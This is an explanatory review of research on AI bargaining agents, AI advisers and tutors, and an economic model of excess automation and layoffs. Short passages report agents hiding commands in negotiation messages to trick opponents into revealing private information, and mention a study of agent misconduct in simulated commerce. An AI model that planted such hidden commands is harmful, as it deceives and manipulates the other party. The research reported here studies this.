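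Asking more sellers could save shoppers a lot, up to a point. Suppose car dealers would sell the same model at prices spread evenly between $18,000 and $22,000. A buyer who asks one dealer pays $20,000 on average. The lowest offer averages $19,000 if the buyer asks three dealers and $18,200 if the buyer asks 19. Asking another 80 would save only $160 more. The poorest customers lose most by having no agent, while the difference between 19 enquiries and 99 is hardly worth paying for. Sharp and colleagues make a related point, that adding more agents soon brings little benefit when the agents are very alike.

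Agents could narrow gaps, partly because rich people already have lawyers, brokers and assistants. A cheap agent that compares prices, spots deceptive offers or fills in benefits forms does more for people without such help. Sharp and colleagues add that the cost of running models is falling, so a basic version may become good enough for most purposes.

In Project Deal, some participants told their agents to be friendly and others told them to bargain hard, but hard bargaining brought no significant advantage in prices or sales. This is a small piece of evidence that a shy person with a good agent may do as well as a skilled haggler. Anthropic notes that the result seems to conflict with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that outcomes do depend on who gives the instructions.

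People who aren't using an agent can also benefit from other people's agents. In Zhu, Thain and colleagues' *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three and could let an agent make their moves. Groups without access to the agent achieved 54 percent of the largest possible gain, and groups with access achieved about 8 percentage points more. Roughly half of the improvement went to people who weren't using the agent, because it proposed trades that benefited both sides. However, the improvement is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of assistance. Every player also had access to the same agent, so the study doesn't show what happens when some people have a better one.

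Nobody knows yet whether richer people will have better agents. Sharp and colleagues propose tracking who uses agents by income and place, and how much worse free agents perform than paid ones. Project Deal assigned its models at random, so it can show how much money people lose by having a weaker agent, but not who would end up with one. The loss would be trivial on most purchases but serious on a few large ones. For example, a 2 percent loss would be 40 cents on a $20 lamp but $6,000 on a $300,000 house.

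### A basic agent for everyone

One proposed remedy is to guarantee everyone an agent of decent quality, which Sharp and colleagues call "universal basic agency". A government could run such an agent itself or subsidise private ones, but some people could still buy better agents.

Such a guarantee would probably prevent the worst mistakes. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the companies' middle-ranking models accepted loss-making contracts in only 0.6 percent of negotiations, compared with 19 percent for the weakest. It would also serve buyers fairly well. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35 percent of the profit, and a GPT-5.2 buyer got only 38 percent.

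Sellers are harder to help. Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, a GPT-5-mini seller kept 48 percent of the profit and a GPT-5.2 seller kept 62 percent. Most people are sellers only when they sell their labour, but their income depends on that deal. AI companies are already considering agents that negotiate pay, according to ifeng Tech. These figures come from a supply contract, so applying them to a wage negotiation would be a stretch. But if something similar held there, a worker with the basic agent could lose a lot to an employer with the best one.

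The guaranteed agent would also have to keep improving, because an agent that bargained well enough last year can be weak against this year's models. This would make the guarantee expensive. Sharp and colleagues warn that a government scheme with a single provider could leave people stuck with it and weaken competition, which might increase inequality instead of reducing it. Subsidies that people can spend on any agent avoid this, though higher prices for agents would absorb some of the money. Another option is to cap how powerful anyone's agent may be. That would stop wasteful upgrades, but also the ones that make contracts more valuable, and Sharp and colleagues expect caps to hold back innovation.

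#### Matching agents of similar ability

Another possible remedy is to let agents prove how capable they are, so that they can deal with others at their own level. Pattison and colleagues want agents to tell websites whom they act for and why, and agents could also include proof of their ability. Matching has some appeal because, in Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. Some of that difference is due to different items.

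But matching divides the market. If the owner of a second-hand snowboard has a strong agent and the only person who wants it has a weak one, the deal doesn't happen and both lose. It also isn't clear what the proof would certify. The name of the model isn't enough, since Alibaba's flagship bargained well against some opponents and badly against others depending on its role, and the patience setting can affect results more than the difference between models.

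People and companies with strong agents would also have little reason to take part. A shop whose agent gets better terms from customers with weak agents gains nothing by avoiding those customers, so the law would have to force it to. Even then, most customers deal with companies, not with each other, and a rule requiring a large retailer to use an agent of the same grade as the customer's would be hard to enforce.

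A rule on conduct might achieve more. Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers look after a client while keeping the outcome fair, ifeng Tech reports, and is working on norms for how its models should treat each other. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, in which one agent hid commands in its messages to try to trick its opponent into giving away private information. A ban on such tricks would protect weak agents without requiring everyone to have the same model. In a simulation of competing businesses, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that stronger agents were no more likely to direct misconduct at weaker ones. However, those agents had no certificates to read, and a certificate that lets weak agents find each other also helps a dishonest seller identify the customers who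 are easiest to cheat.

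## The same AI tool in different hands

Even with equally good agents, some people might get more out of them than others. Know-how and computing power are both part of the warning about learning agents, and they have the same role in the contest model. But an AI tool can also supply a skill that its user lacks, in which case the least skilled should gain most. To find out who gains most, researchers give people of different ability the same tool and compare them with similar people who didn't get it.

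### A business adviser in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested an AI adviser on 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food joints and poultry farms. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits ran from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to about $340 near the top.

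A randomly chosen group of owners got free use of a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023. They asked it questions such as how to motivate employees, expand a shop or raise healthy chickens. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions and explained how to carry them out. The other owners got a standard business guide, so both groups had received some help and had the same reason to exaggerate how well they were doing in the surveys that followed.

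Over the next two months, the adviser made little difference on average, with an estimated gain of 0.05 standard deviations on an index of revenue and profit. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16. But owners whose businesses had been below the median before the trial did worse with the adviser, by the equivalent of nearly 10 percent of their profit or revenue, while owners above the median did about 15 percent better. With changes of that size, a strong business that had earned four times as much as a weak one would earn about five times as much.

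The weaker owners' loss is better established than the stronger owners' gain, because the data are also consistent with a very small loss for the stronger owners. But the gap between the two groups is statistically significant, and Otis and colleagues had registered this comparison before the trial.

Owners who were better at business benefited more from the adviser. Differences in compute can't explain the gap, because the adviser was free and the same for everyone. Experience with AI doesn't seem to explain it either, since owners who had already used ChatGPT benefited no more than the others.

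It is less clear why advice would do harm. In the 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues concluded that the weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops this explanation. It finds that the owners differed in which advice they chose to carry out, and that neither their questions nor the answers account for the gap. This is easier to believe, because bad advice does no harm until someone follows it. Still, both explanations come from the same trial, so neither should be held too firmly.

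Choosing well among the adviser's suggestions could make a large difference. Say a restaurant owner gets five suggestions and has time to carry out two. Two of the five would each add $10 to monthly profit, and the other three would each cost $10 a month, like a discount that attracts no new customers. An owner who can spot the good ones gains $20 a month, while one who picks at random loses $4 on average.

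### Tools that help novices most

In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer-support staff, by contrast, novices gained most from an AI assistant. Sharp and colleagues list it with three other studies in which AI raised the productivity of less experienced staff, which they call a "levelling-up effect". Otis and colleagues put the gains in research of this kind at roughly half a standard deviation, far more than is consistent with their own data for the average Kenyan owner.

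The type of work probably explains much of the contrast. Support staff answer similar questions all day, and a novice can send a suggested reply after changing a few words. If the reply is wrong, the customer will soon write back. An experienced colleague gains less because they would have written something similar anyway.

Otis and colleagues stress that business advice can't be copied and pasted. The owner has to carry it out, and may lack the money or skill to do so. Results also take longer to show. An owner who changes the menu may not know for months whether it helped, because sales vary for many other reasons.

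When an AI tool helps less skilled workers most, it narrows the gap in what people produce. The effect on the pay gap depends on employers, who might respond by hiring fewer juniors.

### A tutor in Sierra Leone

The stronger students gained most in a trial in Sierra Leone, even though school maths is more routine than running a restaurant. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on the trial, which included 1,763 students in 48 classes. Within each school and grade, a randomly chosen half of the classes used the tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The students worked in pairs, sharing one device, and their teachers planned the lessons.

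Scores in these classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others. That would move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile, and Google and Fab AI equate it with more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49.

The gain was 0.195 larger for every standard deviation by which a student started ahead. A student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one who started equally far below it gained about 0.06. The tutor widened the gap between these two students by about a fifth. Unlike in Kenya, few students seem to have lost out. The estimated effect is negative only for students more than 1.3 standard deviations below the average, roughly the weakest tenth, and a straight-line estimate is least reliable at the extremes.

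Google has an interest in good results, but an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, developed and ran the tests. A company trying to sell a tutor also wouldn't invent the finding about weaker students.

About 76 percent of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions, and only 2 percent gave a solution outright. This is sensible teaching, since a student who copies answers learns little, but students need fluent reading to understand a guiding question and some maths to answer it. Google and Fab AI suspect that a lack of motivation, reading skill and digital literacy held the weaker students back. In some pairs, the stronger student may also have taken over the device.

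A tool therefore doesn't help weaker users catch up just because the work is routine. The support assistant gives novices replies they couldn't have written, while the tutor is designed to withhold the answer. The user's ability to judge the output also matters, but less in a classroom than in a business, because a teacher can correct misunderstandings.

Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas. If students there gain more from a tutor like the one in the trial than students in rich countries do, the gap between countries will shrink even as the gap within each classroom grows.

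### Who writes the best instructions?

An adviser or tutor leaves the user to act, but an agent acts by itself, so the user's skill has to go into the instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra study what they call "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue one's own aims.

The participants wrote instructions for agents that haggled over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could instead trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any deal between them split a $4,000 gain. Everyone wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling, and could test them in simulations as often as they liked. They all had the same facts, and they had the same goal because their bonuses depended on how much their agents gained.

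The results still varied widely. According to a summary of the study, eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, differences among the people who wrote the instructions account for about 73 percent of the variation in how the agents divided the money. The summary lists 299 participants, plus 304 people who haggled in person for comparison. The variance of the agents' results was 16.5 percent higher than that of the people haggling for themselves, which makes the typical distance from the average about 8 percent larger. About 35 percent of the deals between people split the money evenly, compared with 14 percent of the deals between agents.

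The company eLLMo sells simulated shoppers that depend on detailed instructions, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. But slides by Imas and colleagues support the main point. Embeddings, which turn text into numbers that a computer can compare, explain 63 percent of the variation.

Even so, the 73 percent probably overstates how much lasting skill matters. Each person wrote only one set of instructions per role, so a good result could come from ability or from one lucky draft, and the same person might do badly with the next car. Differences in effort could matter too, because the bonus was the average gain divided by 1,000 and could not exceed $4, so some participants may not have bothered to run many simulations. A better test would have the same people write instructions for several different deals with more money at stake.

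Personal characteristics such as gender and personality explain only about 17 percent of the variation in this skill. eLLMo reports that women's agents did better than men's at selling, although women did worse than men when people negotiated in person. If that holds up, machine fluency may partly change who does well, and the total gap between people could grow without the same people staying ahead.

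### Why tough instructions made no difference

Instructions to bargain hard brought no significant advantage in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but Anthropic attributed almost all of this to their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average.

This conflicts with the finding on machine fluency less than it seems to. Toughness is only one feature of a set of instructions, whereas Imas and colleagues measured the effect of everything people wrote. An asking price is also an instruction, and choosing a good one takes skill. Anthropic was right to adjust for the asking price, because people may ask more for things that are worth more, but the adjustment also removes any advantage from knowing what price to ask.

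The people in Project Deal also only had to answer Claude's questions instead of writing a strategy. A good interviewer can draw out a minimum price or a preference that the user would have forgotten to mention, so participants may have needed much less of the fluency that the Camry experiment required. They all worked for an AI company, so they probably differed less in this skill than the general public does.

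Toughness may just be a poor strategy. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which participants wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents. Warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*. This is only a correlation, since people who choose a warm tone may also write better instructions in other ways.

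Rewording a request may not help much either. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one agent holds some money and another asks for it. Across 1,049 games among fifteen agents, the holder's identity explained about half of the variation in how much the asker received, and the asker's identity explained about 2 percent. Rewriting the request left the outcomes equivalent. But the holder had orders to keep the money, so persuasion was unusually hard. The experimenters also varied the framing through a single clause, so the result is weak evidence about a whole strategy for buying a car.

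#### Know-how that anyone can copy

The competition also rewarded more technical skills, such as hiding commands in messages to the other agent. Entrants prepared by testing their instructions in practice negotiations over a used lamp, according to MIT Sloan. Finding instructions that work takes skill, but a friend with hardly any can then paste them into another agent in seconds.

Two people can't use the same chip at full capacity at once, but they can use the same instructions. An advantage from clever instructions should therefore fade faster than one from compute, unless its owner keeps the instructions secret. A company that negotiates thousands of contracts can keep its instructions secret and continue improving them, while most individuals will have to rely on publicly available ones.

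Spending money on know-how may or may not be wasteful, depending on what the know-how is for. In the Camry deal, a side that writes better instructions gains mostly at the other's expense. If buyers and sellers all paid for courses in writing instructions, the effects would largely cancel out, as with upgrades to stronger agents. A restaurant owner who learns to recognise good advice may win some customers from the place next door, but may also waste less food or cook better meals, and to that extent the money spent on learning is an ordinary investment.

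### Leaving the task to the agent

If people lose money by choosing badly among an AI's suggestions, letting the AI decide might help. Zhu and colleagues compared three kinds of help from the same AI model in their trading game with coloured chips. An "advisor" proposed a move, a "coach" commented on a move the player had drafted, and a "delegate" moved without asking.

Only the delegate noticeably improved the groups' results, and even that improvement is statistically uncertain. The AI's proposals were better than the players' own in all three versions. But players with the advisor or the coach changed or ignored the proposals and drifted back towards the trades people make without help. Players also liked being in control, with 44 percent preferring the advisor and only 19 percent the delegate.

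In this game, people did worse by overruling good advice, whereas in Kenya good judgment seems to have been what made the advice useful. The likely reason for the difference is how good the AI was compared with its user. Zhu and colleagues had set up their agent so that it outperformed human traders, which meant overruling it usually cost money. GPT-4 had no such advantage over a competent restaurant owner who knew the neighbourhood.

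If an agent is better at a task than all of its users, leaving the task to it should bring everyone to about the same level, and the weakest should gain most. The chip game makes this look easier than it will often be, because the researchers wrote the agent's instructions and the goal was just to earn as much as possible. Someone who asks an agent to find a flat or run a shop has to explain much more. A trial could test the prediction by measuring people's skill first, then comparing how much weak and strong users gain from the same agent.

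### Will know-how keep its value?

Sharp and colleagues expect specialised technical skill to matter less as people delegate harder tasks in ordinary language. They point to ChatGPT, which has spread much further in poorer countries than earlier, more technical AI tools did. Project Deal required even less technical skill, since users only had to answer interview questions.

Poor judgment should also do less harm with better models. In the restaurant example, only two of the adviser's five suggestions were good, and a skilled owner ended up $24 ahead of one who picked at random. If four of the five were good, the skilled owner would still gain $20, but the owner picking at random would gain $12 on average, so the gap would shrink to $8. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the Kenyan result could be quite different with a current model.

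But people also trust better models with bigger decisions. If each suggestion could gain or lose three times as much money, the gap would be back at $24. Judgment loses its value only if the AI's mistakes become rarer faster than the stakes rise.

Know-how could also become worth more as people run more agents. Sharp and colleagues compare using many agents at once to directing a workforce. Suppose a good manager of agents earns $2 more per task than a poor one, and each agent does ten tasks a day. The good manager then earns $20 more a day if both run one agent, and $1,000 more if both run 50.

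Sharp and colleagues doubt that the levelling-up effect will survive the move from assistants to agents that run whole workflows. Their doubt seems justified, because the effect depends on a novice still doing the job. A novice who sends replies drafted by an assistant becomes more productive, but when an agent answers customers itself, the benefit goes to the agent's owner and perhaps to the person who directs and checks it.

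Skill at phrasing instructions will probably lose its value first, because software can ask follow-up questions and people can copy what works. Knowing what to aim for and noticing when the result is bad seem likely to stay valuable longer. The Kenyan trial fits this prediction, since success in business predicted who gained and earlier use of ChatGPT didn't. The main evidence against the prediction is a brief remark in the slides by Imas and colleagues that better models made "not much of a difference", which suggests that good phrasing may stay valuable for a while.

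How quickly the gap closes also depends on what developers build. An AI adviser could ask a struggling owner about the business first, then make one suggestion instead of five and include a cheap way to test it before the owner spends much money. Google and Fab AI want students who start behind to benefit most from their tutor, but they think this will take deliberate work on teaching methods and classroom activities rather than follow automatically from more capable models.

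## Companies that replace staff with AI

When an agent takes over a whole job, the employer saves a wage, but the person who did the job has less to spend at other companies. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argue that competing companies will therefore replace more staff than is good even for their own shareholders. They call this an automation arms race, which is close to the wording of the warning about learning agents, but they also provide a model that anyone can check, which the warning lacks.

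### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually study automation with a task model, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and each task goes to the worker or machine that can do it most cheaply. An accountant's assistant, for example, might collect receipts, enter figures, look for mistakes and explain the result to the client. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) describes AI in these terms, as an increase in the set of tasks that capital can do in place of labour.

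Automating tasks doesn't necessarily cause unemployment. In that model, the wage adjusts until everyone has work somewhere in the economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo, who developed much of the task framework, add that new technology creates new tasks for people.

The number of jobs also depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose an accounting office prepares 100 tax returns a week, and AI does half the work on each. If the price drops and customers want 200 returns, the office needs as many staff as before. If they want only 110, it needs 45 percent fewer.

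*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simulated labour market where AI systems apply for jobs alongside people and firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant. AI workers added 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when demand responded little to price, and almost nothing when demand responded strongly. Making AI cheaper relative to people reduced displacement, because firms expanded and hired more people.

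### Who bears the cost of a layoff

The model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leaves out this expansion and focuses on the spending lost when workers are laid off. Suppose five identical firms have customers who include their own workers. A worker does each task for a wage of 1, and an AI does it equally well for 0.3, so replacing the worker saves *s* = 0.7.

The worker gets 30 percent of the lost wage back through a new job or benefits, which leaves a loss of 0.7. Workers spend half of their income on what these five firms sell, so each automated task cuts the firms' combined sales by half of 0.7, a demand loss of ℓ = 0.35. The firms are the same size, so each bears a fifth of that, or 0.07. In general, a firm keeps the whole saving *s* but bears only ℓ/*N* of the lost demand, where *N* is the number of firms.

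What stops the firms from automating everything is the cost of fitting AI into their work. The easiest tasks cost almost nothing to hand over, and each further task costs more. Once a firm has automated a fraction *a* of its tasks, the next one costs *k* × *a*, with *k* = 1 in this example. The firm stops when that cost equals what the task brings in:

*ka* = *s* − ℓ/*N*, so *a* = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* = 0.7 − 0.07 = 0.63.

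If the five firms decided together, they would count the whole demand loss:

*ka* = *s* − ℓ, so *a* = (*s* − ℓ)/*k* = 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35.

When all firms automate the same fraction, each firm gains *sa* − ℓ*a* − *ka*²/2 per task position, where the last term is the total integration cost. The table compares the two outcomes. Its last row assumes that every laid-off worker ends up with exactly 30 percent of the old wage.

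| | Firms decide together | Each firm decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 35% | 63% |
| Firm's gain per task position | 0.061 | 0.022 |
| Workers' income, compared with before | 76% | 56% |
| Gini coefficient of workers' incomes | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Both sides lose from the extra automation. The last task a firm automates saves it 0.70, but the firm spends 0.63 on integration and loses 0.07 in sales, so it breaks even. The other four firms together lose another 0.28 in sales.

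More competitors make this worse by leading each firm to automate more of its tasks. A monopolist would automate 35 percent, because it bears the whole loss of demand. Two firms would each automate about 53 percent, and the share would not exceed 70 percent however many firms competed.

The firms can end up poorer than if AI had never existed. Suppose integration is free and an AI costs 0.7 per task, which saves 0.3. Each firm still gains by automating everything, because each task it automates saves it 0.3 and loses it only 0.07 in sales. But once all five firms have done so, each saves 0.3 per task and loses 0.35 in sales. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off.

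These figures leave out customers' gain from lower prices. The firms produce as much as before, so when people spend less, the price falls. If sales were originally twice the wage bill, the price would be 11 percent lower at 63 percent automation. Anyone who still has a full income benefits from this, but the lower price doesn't make up for losing 70 percent of a wage.

### Is it really a race?

The term "arms race" fits this basic version poorly. A firm would automate 63 percent of its tasks whether its rivals automated everything or nothing, so no firm is automating to get ahead of the others. The firms harm each other through an externality, as fishing boats do when they overfish the same stock.

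When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI produces more than a worker does, the firms in their model enter an actual race. A firm that automates more than its rivals then also sells more and takes some of their customers. But all the firms do the same, so these gains cancel out, as they do when everyone upgrades to a better bargaining agent.

If an AI produces only 10 percent more per task and sales again start at twice the wage bill, firms automate 76 percent of their tasks, while the level that maximises their joint profit stays at 35 percent. The gain of 0.022 per position becomes a loss of about the same size. Better AI therefore hurts the firms in this model, although customers get more goods at a lower price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates this benefit.

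### Why only a tax removes the incentive

In this model, the most direct remedy is to tax each firm for the sales that other firms lose when it automates. In the first example, the tax is 0.28 on every automated task. Each firm then stops automating at 0.70 − 0.28 − 0.07 = 0.35, which is where the five firms would have stopped if they had decided together.

Both firms and workers benefit from this tax as long as firms get back more than about 60 percent of the revenue. The tax raises 0.098 per position. If all of that goes back to the firms in equal lump sums, each gains 0.061 per position, as under a joint decision. If none of it does, each loses 0.037 per position, which is worse than having no tax. Firms need about 0.059 back to be as well off as before, which leaves 0.039 for laid-off workers. Workers gain even if the firms get everything back, because with less automation they keep 76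 percent of their former income instead of 56 percent.

A basic income doesn't change the incentive to automate, because in the model, everyone receives the same payment, employed or not. The payment raises every firm's sales by the same amount, however much the firm automates. A layoff still removes the same wage from the economy, so the calculation still gives 63 percent.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, replies in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that this result follows from how the original paper defines basic income. He argues that a secure income lets people retrain, start a business or wait for a better job, so they recover more of their lost wage. He is right about the definition, and the paper also warns against reading its result as a verdict on every form of basic income. But waiting for a better job can also mean going longer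 without a wage. Santens cites a study of Alaska's yearly dividend that found no effect on overall employment. That eases the fear that people would stop working, but it doesn't show that laid-off workers recover faster.

In the model, retraining helps but does not solve the problem. If workers recovered 60 percent of their lost wages instead of 30 percent, the demand loss would fall to 0.20. Firms would automate 66 percent of their tasks, instead of the 50 percent they would choose together. Workers would keep 74 percent of their former income instead of 56 percent, so retraining might be worthwhile even though it slightly increases automation. The gap between what firms choose separately and together closes only if workers recover their whole wage. If their new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little.

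A tax on profits doesn't work either, because a firm that keeps three quarters of its profit still wants to make as much profit as possible. Profit-sharing does slightly better, since workers spend some of what they receive on the firms' products. But even if workers received all the profits, automation would fall only from 63 to 58 percent.

The five firms could also agree to stop at automating 35 percent of their tasks. A firm that broke the agreement and went to 63 percent would raise its gain from 0.061 to 0.100 and cut each of the others' to 0.042. Petrol stations can discourage cheating on a price agreement by matching a price cut within minutes. Automation is harder to see from outside and harder to reverse, so the other firms have no equally quick response. If only four of the five kept an agreement, they would automate 42 percent of their tasks and the fifth would stay at 63 percent.

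#### From the model to a real tax

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reviews several taxes on AI that politicians and executives have proposed. Many are based on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, and Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo suggested a 10 percent surcharge on token bills. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised the idea of a 3 percent levy on revenue from model usage.

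In the example, these taxes would have little effect. The tax needed is 0.28 on an AI that costs 0.30, which nearly doubles the price. A 10 percent surcharge adds only 0.03 and lowers automation from 63 to 60 percent. The surcharge would also shrink as AI gets cheaper, while the harm from a layoff stays the same. These taxes could still raise money for displaced workers, which is the purpose of Weinberg's tax.

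A token tax also applies to AI use whether or not it replaces workers. A nurse who uses AI to write better notes uses tokens without replacing anyone, while a call centre might replace half its staff with a model that uses very few. Wossnig lists further objections by Dave Friedman, including that AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens and could change the count to pay less.

Taxing automated tasks directly would avoid some of this, but someone has to decide which tasks count as automated. If a firm buys AI and then hires fewer people, it may have automated some of its work or just lost customers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier critics of robot taxes found them hard to define and administer for similar reasons. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll records and audits of what firms buy would allow a rough measure of automation.

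A rough estimate of the right tax rate could be enough. In the example, a tax at half the right rate, with the money returned to the firms, would recover three quarters of the profit they lose by deciding separately. A bigger problem is that firms could move the work to a country without the tax. Boston University's *New BU Research Reveals an AI Layoff Trap* reports that the two researchers see this as a reason for countries to act together.

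### Where does the money go?

The model covers one group of identical firms over one period and assumes that their owners spend nothing on the firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider these assumptions conservative and expect the real problem to be worse. Some of the assumptions are probably not conservative, including the one about owners' spending.

In one of the paper's extensions, owners spend part of their profits on the firms' products. If they spent half, firms would automate 58 percent of their tasks instead of 63 percent, so excess automation would shrink by less than a fifth.

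This extension still leaves out the companies that supply the AI. At 63 percent automation, each firm pays 0.19 per task position for AI and 0.20 to integrate it, while workers lose 0.44. If both costs are payments to someone, the recipients gain 0.39, nearly as much as the workers lose. Most of the lost sales would return if the recipients spent this money as workers do. They may not, because much of it goes to distant companies and wealthy shareholders. But a model that treats this money as lost will exaggerate the fall in demand for the economy as a whole.

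Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, avoid this problem by modelling a town or region instead of a whole economy. The income still goes to someone, but to model suppliers and owners who live and shop elsewhere. This kind of demand loss is plausible in a town that depends on a few large offices.

Popular versions of the story are less careful. An essay from Citrini Research about a coming collapse in demand caused some panic early in 2026. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* dismissed the scenario as a familiar error, one that contradicts basic price theory. That criticism was not a reply to the layoff-trap model, which does allow prices to fall.

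*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which prices, wages and investment can all adjust. Households differ in skill and wealth, and part of the profit from automation can go to owners outside the country. Automation lowers total consumption in the model when low-skilled workers lose many tasks, find it harder to move up and own little of the new technology. It raises consumption when productivity is higher and ownership is broader. Bayraktar's rough indicators place the United States near the boundary between the two cases, so a fall in demand is possible there but far from certain.

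In another extension, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let wages adjust. If layoffs pushed the wage down to 0.9, replacing a worker would save less. Firms would then automate 54 percent of their tasks, compared with 29 percent if they decided together at that wage. The gap between the two shares would narrow only from 28 to 25 percentage points, and the workers who kept their jobs would earn less.

#### How long does the loss last?

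The assumption that workers recover only 30 percent of their wage may be too pessimistic. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman Sachs economists find displaced workers take about five weeks longer to get a new job, with those aged 35 and over hit hardest. Five weeks' pay is about a tenth of a year's income. The full loss is larger, because the usual search takes time too and the new job may pay less. If workers instead recovered 80 percent of their wage, the demand loss would be only 0.10, and firms would automate 68 percent of their tasks, when 60 percent would be best for them jointly.

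Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research from 1993 in which workers displaced by layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. If AI takes over similar jobs everywhere at once, finding a new job could also become harder.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the layoff-trap model. In one version, laid-off workers crowd each other out of the remaining jobs. In another, a firm's automation erodes the skills of the workers it later lays off. When firms are identical, both versions lead to the same amount of automation and the same tax. When firms are unequal, skill erosion causes a larger total loss than crowding, and some laid-off workers have a much harder time finding work than others.

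A firm with half the market bears half of the sales lost when it replaces staff, so it has a much stronger reason to hold back than a firm with 1% of the market. Excess automation should therefore be greatest in industries with many small competitors, whereas in an arms race the companies with the most computing power would do the most damage.

### When one firm's layoffs lead to another's

Banerjee and Wang describe a different trap, in which firms automate because others have. A local service firm can either keep its full team and use AI to help them, or replace most of them with AI. The full team earns more from each customer, perhaps because people check the work and adapt it to the client. But the firm must pay the team even when business is slow, while it pays for AI only when using it.

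Suppose a full team costs 100 and an automated firm needs only 40 worth of staff. Before wages, a firm with a full team earns 50 cents for every dollar of local spending per firm, and an automated firm earns 30 cents. Local spending per firm is 320 when everyone has a job and 272 when all the firms have automated. One firm's profit then depends on what the others do:

| | Others keep their staff | Others automate |
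|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its staff | 60 | 36 |
| Firm automates | 56 | 42 |

A firm does best to keep its staff if the other firms keep theirs. If the others automate, customers have less to spend, and the firm does best to automate too. The town can get stuck in either situation, with each firm earning 60 if they all keep their staff and 42 if they all automate.

A temporary subsidy could help here. Once enough firms had rehired, local spending would make it profitable for them to keep their staff after the subsidy ended. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, by contrast, firms would go back to automating too much as soon as a tax ended.

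Falling wages counteract the second trap by making rehiring cheaper. Banerjee and Wang show that the trap can still persist if lower wages also reduce local spending enough. The trap disappears if AI becomes so good that automating is profitable whatever other firms do, the case Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas analyse. So it matters for policy whether firms are reacting to each other's layoffs or would have laid people off anyway.

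### Fewer jobs for beginners

The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment comes from young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees, up to June 2026, to compare occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

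Employers mostly reduced the number of young people they employed by hiring fewer of them, and base pay hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was steady or growing where they use it to support their own work. This pattern fits the task model well. If AI is the cause, the gap is growing mainly between young people who get a first job in the affected occupations and those who don't.

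Other causes could explain part of the pattern. More and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But it remains when they leave out technology companies, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the popular explanations based on the technology sector and interest rates. They present their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

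In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without a degree. They used a national household survey and chose June to August because many new graduates look for work then. Including graduates who want a job but aren't looking for one didn't change the result.

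Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a hotel instead isn't counted in the exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. The survey may also be too small to show a modest change, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider such surveys imprecise for small groups.

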